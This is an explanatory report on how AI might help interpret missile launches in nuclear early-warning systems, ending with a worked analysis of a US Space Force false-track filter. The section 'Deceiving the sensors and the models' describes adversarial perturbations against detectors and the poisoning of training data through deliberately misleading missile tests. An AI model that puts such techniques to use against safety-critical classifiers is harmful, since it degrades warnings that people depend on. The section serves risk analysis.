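# AI in Nuclear Early Warning: How Nuclear-Armed States Use It to Interpret Missile Launches

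## How nuclear-armed states detect a missile attack

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches with satellites and radars and reporting them while the missiles are still in flight. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only the first three have both warning satellites and long-range warning radars of their own. The basic design of this equipment dates from the Cold War, but some nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to it, mainly software that learns from examples how to sort and interpret sensor data.

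Three steps come between a missile launch and a response. Sensors and their operators detect the launch and report it. Commanders then judge whether it is part of an attack and, if so, the attack's target and size, a step called attack assessment. Finally, a national leader decides whether to respond. A program that detects a rocket plume does not establish whose rocket it is or why it was launched, but public debate about AI and nuclear weapons often treats these steps as one.

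Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of systems that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The United States has perhaps 250 such systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US network grew piece by piece, without a single overall design. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had a missile that those radars could not detect. The US Air Force added missile-warning radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s.

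### From ignition to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, and then its warheads coast through space and fall on their targets. Warning satellites detect heat, so they have to catch the missile early, while its exhaust is bright in the infrared. The main American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose six satellites were launched between 2011 and 2022. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet, each carries a scanner that sweeps the Earth continuously and a more sensitive sensor that steps between smaller regions and stares at each. Onboard software picks out likely events and transmits them. The satellite also sends down the raw readings so that computers on the ground can process the same scene again.

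Software then joins successive readings into a track, the path of one presumed object. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds can produce a false track, one that resembles a missile's when there is no missile. Filters and operators discard most false tracks before anyone senior hears of them.

If a track survives, it goes to people. In the United States, the two most important commands are NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out how the next half hour might go if Russia fired ICBMs at the United States. The schedule is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, so the minutes are best taken as approximate.

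| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and transmits the data to warning teams |
| 4 | NORAD and Strategic Command teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the President and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the response options |
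| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted impact areas |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 17–20 | The President gives an order, and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

A second Congressional Research Service paper, on the President's launch authority, gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and possibly half that for missiles from submarines near the US coast. Warheads arriving in 15 minutes would land before the President in Blair's schedule had finished deliberating. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines offshore to reach their targets undetected. This would be a missed launch, in which the warning system fails to report a real missile.

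The radars detect a missile late in the sequence because it must first climb above their horizon. They send out radio pulses and time the echoes to measure the missile's position and speed, which a computer can use to predict where the warhead will fall. The main American sites are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain.

Waiting for the radar also provides a check on the warning satellite. US practice requires "dual phenomenology", confirmation from two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Glare that fools an infrared sensor returns no radar echo, and a passing satellite that returns an echo has no exhaust plume for the infrared sensor to detect. If each type of sensor were wrong once in a thousand events, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same event once in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the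 physics of the two sensors, but much less so for the computers and communication lines that carry both readings to the same command centre.

Accounts differ on when the second sensor must have detected the missiles. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, the President is on the call before any radar has detected the missiles. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, offers a likely way to reconcile the two accounts. It says that warning data must satisfy the two-sensor test before officials treat it as a viable threat. A first conference could then begin on satellite data alone, with the formal assessment following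 once radar data arrives. If so, a President might hear the response options when only satellite data was available.

### How US operators are to handle error

Much of what the public knows about the rules comes from an instruction that Strategic Command issued in September 2011 and released, with redactions, in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation). Newer rules may have replaced it, and the units have certainly changed. The Air Force ran the satellites in 2011, but a U.S. Space Force publication (2022) assigns the sensors to the Space Force's own warning units.

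In the 2011 U.S. chain of command, the commander of NORAD assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against U.S. forces and allies in their areas, and Strategic Command makes the assessment if one of them cannot. The results go to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Canadian government and a British operations centre. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, the assessment of an attack on North America combines sensor information with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether that information is valid.

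Strategic Command splits the technical work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means finding a launch against background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using the launch point, heading and other data to work out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Operators can adjust the error rate of each, but according to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". A setting sensitive enough to catch fainter plumes also picks up more glare, and filtering out that glare risks missing a missile.

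That setting depends on what the warning is for. Troops within range of short-range missiles have very little time to react, so regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear use, must be "unambiguous", a word the instruction uses repeatedly. Hayes doubts that real sensor data can meet this standard in a crisis and thinks that procedures that assume it can may mislead the people who use them.

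Most of the error-handling rules in the released text concern regional warning, though it uses the same satellites and main ground station. The rules cover false reports of a launch, launches that go unreported, single missiles reported twice under different track numbers, and missiles assigned to the wrong type. The unit at fault must send a cancellation for a false report and correct it by voice. If a technical fault keeps producing errors, the unit can shut off its own outgoing messages. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one action, which weakens the safeguard when a mistaken report would be easiest to believe.

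The instruction also lists ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning, all redacted. Hayes infers that they are largely about timing, including how long a sensor reading takes to become a report, how long a second type of sensor takes to confirm it, and how much time remains before impact. The released text shows that Strategic Command rates an infrared or radar system green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. A system rated green can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area unwatched. The rating measures only coverage, not how often the system's reports are right.

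Detecting a missile's plume is usually easier than working out whether the missile is a threat. Nearly all the missiles this system detects are real, but they are aimed at someone else or at no one. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that operates the satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

### Second strike and launch on warning

The harm a mistaken warning could do depends on how a state plans to respond to it. Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea are the best means of second strike because an attacker cannot easily find them. Missiles in silos are at known, fixed locations, so a state that fears losing them can launch them after it detects an attack and before the warheads land, which is called launch on warning.

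American planners took up launch on warning during the Cold War. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), described it as the best military response to a Soviet submarine attack on the silos. Launch on warning and the related "launch under attack" entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Officials have since said that the United States keeps the capability but does not rely on it. The option still shaped the warning and command systems, which must be able to identify an attack, inform the President and send out an order within half an hour.

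A state that launches on warning depends heavily on its sensors, while one that waits for the first detonations does not need perfect sensors because the explosions confirm the attack. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a false alarm (a mistaken report of attack that reaches people who could act on it) might start a nuclear war. If the state detects a real attack too late or not at all, it might lose its silos. Any change to the warning software shifts the balance between these two risks.

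The likelihood of the bad case is still disputed. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and to estimates that a President would have less than ten minutes to decide. Chambers and colleagues reply that analysts weigh every warning against the international situation, and that even if the assessment were wrong, a massive launch would make sense in very few circumstances. With submarines safe at sea, a President can wait. This is a good argument about the United States, at least in peacetime. It is weaker for a state that keeps most of its deterrent in silos, or in a war that has already damaged the sensors. Chambers and colleagues themselves rate mistakes in the middle of a conflict as the greater risk.

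### Who can detect a launch unaided

Russia has a ring of long-range radars and a satellite fleet whose condition is uncertain. It plans to have ten of the current Tundra satellites. Russian strategic nuclear forces (2025), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, reported that three were working in March 2025 and said their coverage might not be very reliable. In December, another post on the site put the number at perhaps one. Podvig had judged the satellites by how closely each kept to its orbit. That test was sound for the previous generation, which detected missiles against the background of space and had to hold position exactly. The Tundra satellites apparently look straight down and don't need to hold position as exactly, so in January 2026 Podvig wrote on Russian strategic nuclear forces (2026) that it might be too early to write them off.

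China has put warning satellites into orbit and built large radars, though its network is younger than the American and Russian ones. Britain hosts one of the main American radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, and gets its satellite warning from the United States. France has flown experimental warning satellites but has no operational ones and depends on allied data. Israel and India have long-range radars, acquired mainly for missile defence, but no publicly known warning satellites. Israel also receives warning from the United States. Pakistan and North Korea are not publicly known to have much comparable equipment. India and Pakistan are so close together that even excellent sensors would give either country only a few minutes' warning of an attack by the other.

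### Automation before machine learning

Computers have been part of warning systems almost from the start. In the late 1950s the American air-defence system SAGE connected radars to command centres through one of the first computer networks. By the early 1960s computers at the Greenland missile-warning radar were predicting impact points, and a display at NORAD's headquarters showed the number of incoming missiles and the minutes until the first would land. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software compares sensor data with preset thresholds for features such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when the data exceed them.

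All of that is rule-based automation, in which people write the thresholds and logic that the software follows. An engineer might specify, for example, that a hot spot counts as a possible launch if it stays above a certain brightness for several scans and moves as a climbing rocket would. In machine learning, engineers instead supply many labelled examples of launches and of glare or other clutter, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule may be far better than a handwritten one at telling faint plumes from clutter, but it is hard to interpret and depends on the examples, none of which come from a real nuclear attack. A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise reports and answer questions about them, so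 it is more likely to be used on the messages that reach a command centre than at the infrared sensor.

None of these methods removes the trade-off that Strategic Command described in 2011. A machine-learning model that sorts tracks typically gives each one a score, and somebody still has to choose the threshold for reporting a track.

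## What AI can do between a sensor signal and an attack assessment

Nine separate tasks lie between a sensor reading and a leader's briefing, and setting a reporting threshold for tracks configures only one of them. The tasks differ most in whether there is data to train the software on.

| Function | Input | Output | Characteristic error | Examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a plume | Infrared images | Positions of likely heat sources | Cloud glare reported, or a faint plume lost | Daily imagery and many launches |
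| Tracking | Detections in successive images | Tracks, each with a score | A false track kept, or a real one discarded | Launches, clutter, simulations |
| Identifying the missile | Brightness over time, launch site, flight path | Ranked list of missile types | A new missile labelled as a familiar one | Past launches and tests |
| Predicting the path | Track so far and missile type | Future path and impact area | Impact area wrong or too narrow | Physics, tests, simulations; few glider flights |
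| Sensor fusion | Reports from several sensors | One picture with a combined confidence | One shared error counted twice | Launches that several sensors recorded |
| Finding a faulty sensor | Readings and equipment status | A flag on unreliable data | A strange but real event dismissed as a fault | Normal operation and past faults |
| Judging whether launches are an attack | All of the above, plus political and military context | Attack or not, on whom, how large | Hostile intent read into a harmless launch, or the reverse | No nuclear missile attack |
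| Reading signs of preparation | Satellite images, intercepted signals, intelligence reports | Estimate of readiness to fire | An exercise mistaken for preparation | Exercises and routine movements |
| Summarising for leaders | All the outputs above | A short briefing | Doubt left out, or a detail invented | Exercises and archived reports |

Hruby and Miller (2021) described several of these uses in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation. They wrote that most of the applications they covered were hypothetical. The technical literature has grown a great deal since then, but a published method is not evidence that a state has installed it.

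### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

Many of these functions rely on a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "missile" or "clutter". Engineers describe each labelled track in numbers, such as brightness, speed and rate of climb. The model multiplies and adds these numbers, using adjustable weights, to produce a score *p* between 0 and 1. The training program then calculates a penalty, commonly −log *p* if the track was a missile and −log(1 − *p*) if it was clutter, so a confident mistake brings a much larger penalty than a less confident one. It changes each weight slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process many times. Engineers then test the model on labelled tracks kept out of training.

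Each stage needs known answers because, as Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against some ground truth.

A score becomes a report only when it passes the threshold. Imagine 10,000 candidate tracks in a day, of which 20 are missiles. With invented but plausible error rates, the choice might look like this:

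| Threshold | Missiles reported | Missiles missed | False tracks reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 499 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 76% |

At the middle setting, the model rejects 99 per cent of the clutter, but most of its reports are still false because clutter is so much more common than missiles. A better model would improve the results in every row.

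Suppose a model gives a track probability *p* of being a missile, a false report does harm *F*, and a missed missile does harm *M*. Reporting the track has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and staying silent has an expected harm of *pM*, so reporting does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false report, and 0.5 if the two are equally harmful. The rule works only if *p* is a true probability, which it won't be if half the training examples were missiles but only 20 in 10,000 tracks in service are. The training data also doesn't include *F* and *M*. They depend on nuclear policy, including whether the state plans to fire before warheads land, so an engineer who picks the threshold is making part of that policy.

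Civilian developers face the same problem of rare events. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes models smaller than a megabyte that run on a satellite and detect fires in infrared images. The developers measured performance on all the test pixels, very few of which contain fire. A test set with equal numbers of fire and non-fire pixels would have hidden most of the false alarms.

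### From hot pixels to a track

*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 1,000 papers on finding small objects in infrared images. Researchers often call a target "small" if it covers less than 9 by 9 pixels and "dim" if its signal-to-clutter ratio is below 3. This ratio is usually the difference between the target's brightness and the average background, divided by how much the background varies. Even if the background varied purely at random, about 1,350 pixels in a million-pixel image would exceed a ratio of 3 by chance. Real clouds are worse than random noise because their bright edges have no fixed shape and can resemble a target.

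The plume of a large ICBM is much brighter than this. The difficult cases are smaller missiles, launches beneath cloud and newer boosters. According to a manufacturer's announcement on the trade site I-Connect007, the next US warning satellites are meant to detect missiles that burn faster and dimmer. A missile that burns faster also appears in fewer images. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that an attacking missile has three minutes of powered flight, while the more usual figure for long-range missiles is about five.

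Older detection methods compare each pixel with its neighbours, typically in a window between 3 by 3 and 15 by 15 pixels, and flag any point that stands out, which tends to include cloud edges. Other methods treat the image as the sum of a repetitive background and a few isolated bright points, and solve for both. Neither approach needs labelled examples. Deep neural networks, which make up about 64 per cent of the methods in the survey, learn to tell targets from clutter using labelled images. They can handle more varied scenes but need more data and computing power.

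Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that no current algorithm handles all the main difficulties at once, and that the field has no large, realistic dataset covering them. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) adds that a target of a few pixels gives a network very little to learn from, because almost all of the training image is background. A change of sensor or scene makes detection harder still. But military operators have their own archives of launches and clutter, so the open literature may understate what they can do.

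Tracking software takes these detections and predicts where each object should appear next. If it finds a detection nearby, it corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The value of *K*, between 0 and 1 in the simplest case, reflects how much weight the software gives the sensor relative to its own model of the motion. The software usually rejects glare on a cloud within a few images, because glare doesn't accelerate like a rocket. If it doesn't reject the glare, a classifier can score the whole track on its speed, shape and altitude. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a US Space Force project that takes this approach.

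Objects that manoeuvre are harder to track because the software also has to identify their type of motion. *IMMNet* (2026) trains a classifier to do this on simulated tracks, with the correct motion mode labelled at every step. The simulated objects are aircraft within 20 nautical miles of an airport radar, flying at no more than 340 metres per second. An ICBM is moving about 20 times as fast when its engines stop. The published accuracy therefore would not apply to missile warning, though the method might transfer.

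### Identifying the missile and predicting its path

A rocket's infrared brightness rises and falls as each stage ignites, burns out and drops away. Software can compare that curve with a library of earlier launches. Hruby and Miller suggest narrowing the comparison to missiles known to have flown from the same location. The library is large for some types, since US satellites detected hundreds of missiles in 2024 alone, according to the same manufacturer's announcement. For new or rarely tested missiles, Hruby and Miller expect developers to add signatures calculated from the physics of rocket combustion.

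A standard classifier divides all its confidence among the missile types it was trained on, so it labels a new missile as one of those types, possibly with a high score. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but then they need another threshold for how unfamiliar a missile must be to be classed as unknown.

A missile's flight path can also help identify it. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) summarises work by Bartusiak and colleagues that uses segments of trajectories to distinguish hypersonic gliders from ballistic warheads. Accuracy improved as the flight went on, but later classifications left less time to act on them.

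Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines nearly all of its remaining flight, so its position and velocity at that moment fix the impact point. AI can therefore improve the prediction only by improving the measurement of position and velocity. *Space-based Missile Defense* puts the end of powered flight at an altitude of about 200 kilometres for a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres and a three-minute burn. On the most fuel-efficient path, such a missile would then be travelling at about 7.1 kilometres per second, and every error of one metre per second in the measured speed would move the predicted impact point by about six kilometres. An error of 50 metres per second, less than 1 per cent, would move it by about 300 kilometres, which could put a city inside the predicted area when the real target is a missile field.

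A missile's path is harder to predict while its engines are still burning, because an observer doesn't know when they will stop. *Trajectory Prediction Algorithm of Missile Based on Physics-Augmented Deep Learning*, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, combines equations of motion with a neural network for this phase.

Physics helps much less in predicting where a hypersonic glider will land. A rocket accelerates the glider to more than five times the speed of sound, and the glider then steers through the upper atmosphere. Two gliders with the same speed and position at separation can land far apart, so the prediction should be an area, which shrinks as the flight continues. Hypersonic missiles are also dimmer in the infrared, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experimental IR Satellite Heads to GEO to Advance Hypersonic Missile Warning*.

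Baradaran's own predictor shows how far the published work is from that problem. It combines three kinds of neural network and learns from a simulated missile that starts at 80 kilometres altitude and 5.1 kilometres per second. The simulation calculates the missile's position every tenth of a second for five minutes, using fixed values for lift and drag. Nothing in the equations changes the missile's heading, so it never turns left or right. Baradaran reports high accuracy, but the network has learned to reproduce the simulator, whereas a real glider's operator would choose turns that are hard to predict.

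Hruby and Miller suggest matching a glider's possible manoeuvres to likely high-value targets. This would narrow the predicted area, but only by assuming what the enemy wants to hit. An operator might mistake the resulting map for a measurement.

### Combining sensors and finding faults

Fusion software puts readings from different sensors on a common timeline and map, then matches those that belong to the same object. If a missile is 100 times as likely as clutter to produce a given infrared reading, and the same is true of a radar reading, software that treats their errors as independent multiplies the odds of a missile by 10,000, even if both readings came through the same faulty computer. Lin gives the example of a training tape, which is designed to contain everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Software that has only the sensor data can't distinguish the tape from a real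 attack.

When sensors fail in different ways, combining them can greatly reduce both missed detections and false alarms, which adjusting a threshold can't do. Goecks, Woods and Valasek (2020) tested this on small drones in *Combining Visible and Infrared Spectrum Imagery using Machine Learning*. With the confidence threshold fixed at 50 per cent, their combined system detected 71 per cent of the drones, a rate 69 per cent higher than the infrared camera's alone and 30 per cent higher than the visible-light camera's. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7 per cent, roughly a quarter of the infrared camera's and half the visible-light camera's.

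Austin Long, a former official on the US Joint Staff, proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could also fuse warning data with records of past launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness or submarine patrols. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated process, though he gives no figures. A satellite detection and a report of raised readiness might together produce the same score as a satellite detection and a radar track, even though only one sensor has detected anything in the first case. Operators can therefore apply the two-sensor rule only if they can still see what each sensor contributed.

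Software can also look for signs that a sensor has failed. It learns the normal pattern of readings, temperatures and error messages, and flags departures from it. Bouwmans and colleagues describe a detector that identifies defective bright pixels by checking whether the light spreads over neighbouring pixels, as the optics cause a real point of light to do. Agahi argues that such checks could help operators recognise a warning caused by broken equipment.

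Fault-detection software might well classify the signs of a nuclear attack as a sensor malfunction, because an attack might bring dozens of simultaneous launches, jamming and damage to the sensors, none of which appears in peacetime data. Having an engineer investigate when the software flags a fault is safer than having the software switch off the sensor's reports.

### Detecting a launch and inferring intent

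The software's tasks up to this point concern physical objects and equipment, such as determining whether a rocket took off. Operators can usually establish the correct answer soon afterwards, and every launch in the world adds a case to the record.

Part of attack assessment is working out the number of missiles, their launch areas and their predicted impact points from sensor data. The rest is judging what another government has decided to do. Official language tends to combine the two. Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "detection, warning, and attack characterization" as one function. Agahi separates them, arguing that AI may be effective at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to recognise a threat.

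No state has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so a program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect record without being able to detect one. Developers can measure how often an attack-assessment model raises a false alarm over years of ordinary activity, but they have no real attacks to test how often it would miss one. Simulated attacks don't solve this, because the people who write them have to guess how an enemy would begin a nuclear war, and the model learns from that guess. Hruby and Miller warn that developers could build a misunderstanding of an adversary into the rules or data in this way.

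Human commanders have never experienced a nuclear missile attack either. A modern language model can read diplomatic messages, speeches and alert reports, and reason about them without having trained on an attack. The lack of examples therefore doesn't show that AI would judge worse than a commander, but it does mean that nobody knows the error rate of either. A commander can at least ask whether an exercise is under way, telephone the other capital or doubt the entire picture, whereas a model depends on the information and connections that its designers have given it. On a screen, "Attack, 97 per cent" would also look as reliable as "Missile, 97 per cent", although only the missile figure can be based on thousands of checked cases.

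### A satellite launch, a missile test and a dual-capable missile

A satellite launch is the easiest of the three to identify from sensor data. The rocket's plume may closely resemble a missile's, and some space launchers were once missiles. As the rocket accelerates, software that calculates where it would land if its engines stopped will show an impact point moving across one country after another. At an altitude of 200 kilometres, a rocket needs about 7.8 kilometres per second to stay in orbit, only a little more than the 7.1 of the long-range missile described earlier. Once it reaches that speed, it no longer has a predicted impact point. That doesn't rule out an attack, since the Soviet Union once deployed a nuclear missile that could travel part of an orbit before descending. An announcement before the launch would settle the question sooner, if the other side believed it.

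Identification software may correctly report an ICBM during a missile test. A test usually involves one missile, launched from a known test site toward a test range or empty ocean. A model could learn these patterns well. But almost all the long-range missile launches in its training data would be tests, so it might learn that such launches are harmless, and this error would not show until the first real attack. People may also know that a government has announced a test, or that relations have collapsed, which may change what an identical track means.

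A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and even when every sensor and model is right, the most important question, which kind it is carrying, can remain unanswered. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, give the example of Russia's Iskander in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). An infrared satellite measures the heat of the missile's engine, and a radar measures its motion and something of its outer shape, but neither measures what is inside the warhead.

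Hruby and Miller nevertheless write that a well-trained AI system might be better than people at telling a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. They do not explain which measurement would allow this. The claim is plausible if a state uses different missiles for the two roles, or if observers have tracked a convoy from a nuclear storage site to the launcher. A heavier payload might also change the missile's acceleration slightly. These are indirect clues that the other state could remove or fake. If the same type of missile leaves the same launcher with a payload of the same weight and shape, better software will not reveal whether the warhead is nuclear before it lands.

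### Signs of preparation and summaries for leaders

Some evidence appears hours or weeks before a launch, as mobile launchers leave their bases, submarines go to sea and crews move warheads out of storage. Image-recognition software can search satellite photographs for launchers and compare their positions with the usual pattern. It can be trained on many exercises, but these rehearse the real preparations and so should look like them. Launchers may also be concealed, and Hruby and Miller mention "AI camouflage", which hides an object from software more easily than from a human analyst.

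They suggest that when observers have already seen preparations at a site, an infrared detection there could trigger an alert before any other sensor confirms it. Leaders would gain several minutes, and staff could correct the assessment later. But this relaxes the two-sensor check in a crisis, when people already expect an attack and most need independent evidence to check that belief. The surveillance is also dangerous because software that finds mobile launchers can help target them. Hruby and Miller note that China and North Korea rely on such launchers to keep their nuclear forces survivable. If either country feared losing its launchers, it might adopt launch on warning.

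The last step is to condense all this into a briefing that a leader can absorb in a minute or two. According to Saltini and colleagues, US command centres already use software that quickly presents decision options and their consequences. A language model could write the briefing itself. Chernavskikh and Palayer list hallucination, in which a model produces false content, among the faults that could lead a military to misidentify a threat.

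Developers can test for invented facts by comparing summaries with the original messages from exercises, but emphasis is harder to test. A President may react differently to a briefing that opens with "40 missiles, impact in 14 minutes" and closes with "no radar confirmation" than to one that gives the same facts in the opposite order.

### Deceiving the sensors and the models

An opponent can change what a sensor records by launching decoys, setting fires or timing a launch for when glare is strongest. These methods require no knowledge of AI. Machine learning models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer.

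Suppose a simple missile detector scores a 15-by-15-pixel window by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and adding the 225 results. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so its effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can instead change every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the score. These changes add up, and a missile's score may fall below the detection threshold even though the image looks the same to a person. Neural networks are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can defeat them too.

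Doing this to a warning satellite from outside would be difficult. The attacker controls the rocket and perhaps its surroundings, but not the individual pixels, and would normally have no copy of the model. An attacker who had broken into the network would have more direct options. Hruby and Miller describe how an attacker could intercept signals to hide a launch, or a third party could send false signals of an incoming missile as a diversion. Both would also work against rule-based software.

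Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants misleading examples in the training set so that the model makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. Hruby and Miller warn that the poisoning is often hard to detect until the mistake occurs. In missile warning, a foreign state may not need to break in, because its own tests supply much of the data on its missiles. It could use one engine pattern in those tests and keep another for war. Radar confirmation offers some protection, because a missile with an unfamiliar plume still returns an echo.

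## Filtering false missile tracks: a worked example

The best-documented public case of machine learning in missile warning is the Space Force's track-scoring project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It began in 2022, when it won a staff competition at Space Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Space Force's equipment. Anita McCorvey and her team, who keep the current warning satellites and their ground systems running, proposed the idea and won $3 million toward its total budget of $5.4 million, according to the Space Force announcement *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023).

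Crews had to look at too much clutter. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 "false alarms" for every real event. Most of the false alarms were false tracks that crews did not pass on. A "real event" generally means a missile launch by anyone, anywhere, for any purpose.

The filter calculates dozens of features for each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and uses them to sort real events from false ones as the data arrive. Kane likens it to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The filter does not change the existing processing algorithms, so it presumably works on the tracks they produce. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, trained it on real-world data. John Stengel, a director at the company, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the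 company would add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real event. But if the developers chose the threshold after seeing those tracks' scores, they could have set it just below the lowest-scoring real one. The absence of misses would then be weak evidence of how the filter would perform on new tracks. Neither announcement explains how the developers chose the threshold.

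Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders and Kane both describe the aim as showing operators fewer false events, which means hiding some tracks. Stengel described software that would still display the track, with a warning that the object did not look like a real missile. Labelling tracks instead of hiding them lets the crew catch the error if the software rejects a real missile, but leaves them with as many tracks to check as before. The finished product might do both, hiding the obvious clutter and labelling the doubtful cases.

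### Whether the filter entered service

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operational use by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would be installed in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System and begin operating in 2025. No public statement appears to confirm that the filter entered service.

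Several upgrades were reported in this period, but none is confirmed to include the filter. Space Systems Command reported the acceptance of an upgrade to the same satellite system on 25 April 2025, but that upgrade supplied mobile ground stations. On 23 September 2025 the warning squadron at Buckley, in Colorado, accepted new data-processing software for its ground system, according to Space Operations Command. That software could include the filter, but the acceptance is not evidence that it does. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* describes updates that reached crews between Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024, but these improved how data appeared on screen and came before Northrop's delivery date.

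Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still asking companies for AI that could turn missile sensor data into "confidence-scored alerts". That request covers a much wider range of data, so it doesn't show that the filter failed. The filter may well be running today, since the military doesn't have to announce changes to its warning software. But the public evidence shows only a funded project, a successful test and a planned date.

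### Why most remaining tracks are still false

If one event in 1,201 is real, then 6,500 events a month include about five real ones. Removing 80 per cent of the false tracks leaves about 1,300 events, with 240 false tracks for each real one. The share of real events rises from about 0.08 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so a remaining track picked at random would still almost certainly be false, which statisticians call a base-rate effect.

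An operator still gets much longer to examine each track, because a new one now arrives about every 33 minutes instead of about every seven.

However, the Space Force's two figures are hard to reconcile with its other statements. Five real events a month is about 65 a year. In about 2016, an Air Force colonel estimated that there were more than 300 missile events and 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2021, an official quoted by Futurism put ballistic missile launches worldwide at more than 1,000 a year. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the Senate that its sensors had detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 500 a month (Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*).

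Recent wars do not fully explain the difference. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports that the US military had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The figure came from Whiting's predecessor, who left the post in January 2024, so the average was already close to 500 a month or higher when the filter was under development.

Suppose that 500 of the 6,500 monthly events were real. The filter would then look far more impressive:

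| | 1,200 false tracks per real event | 500 real events a month |
|---|---|---|
| Real events a month | 5 | 500 |
| False tracks a month, before the filter | 6,495 | 6,000 |
| False tracks a month, after the filter | 1,299 | 1,200 |
| Real share before | 0.08% | 7.7% |
| Real share after | 0.4% | 29% |

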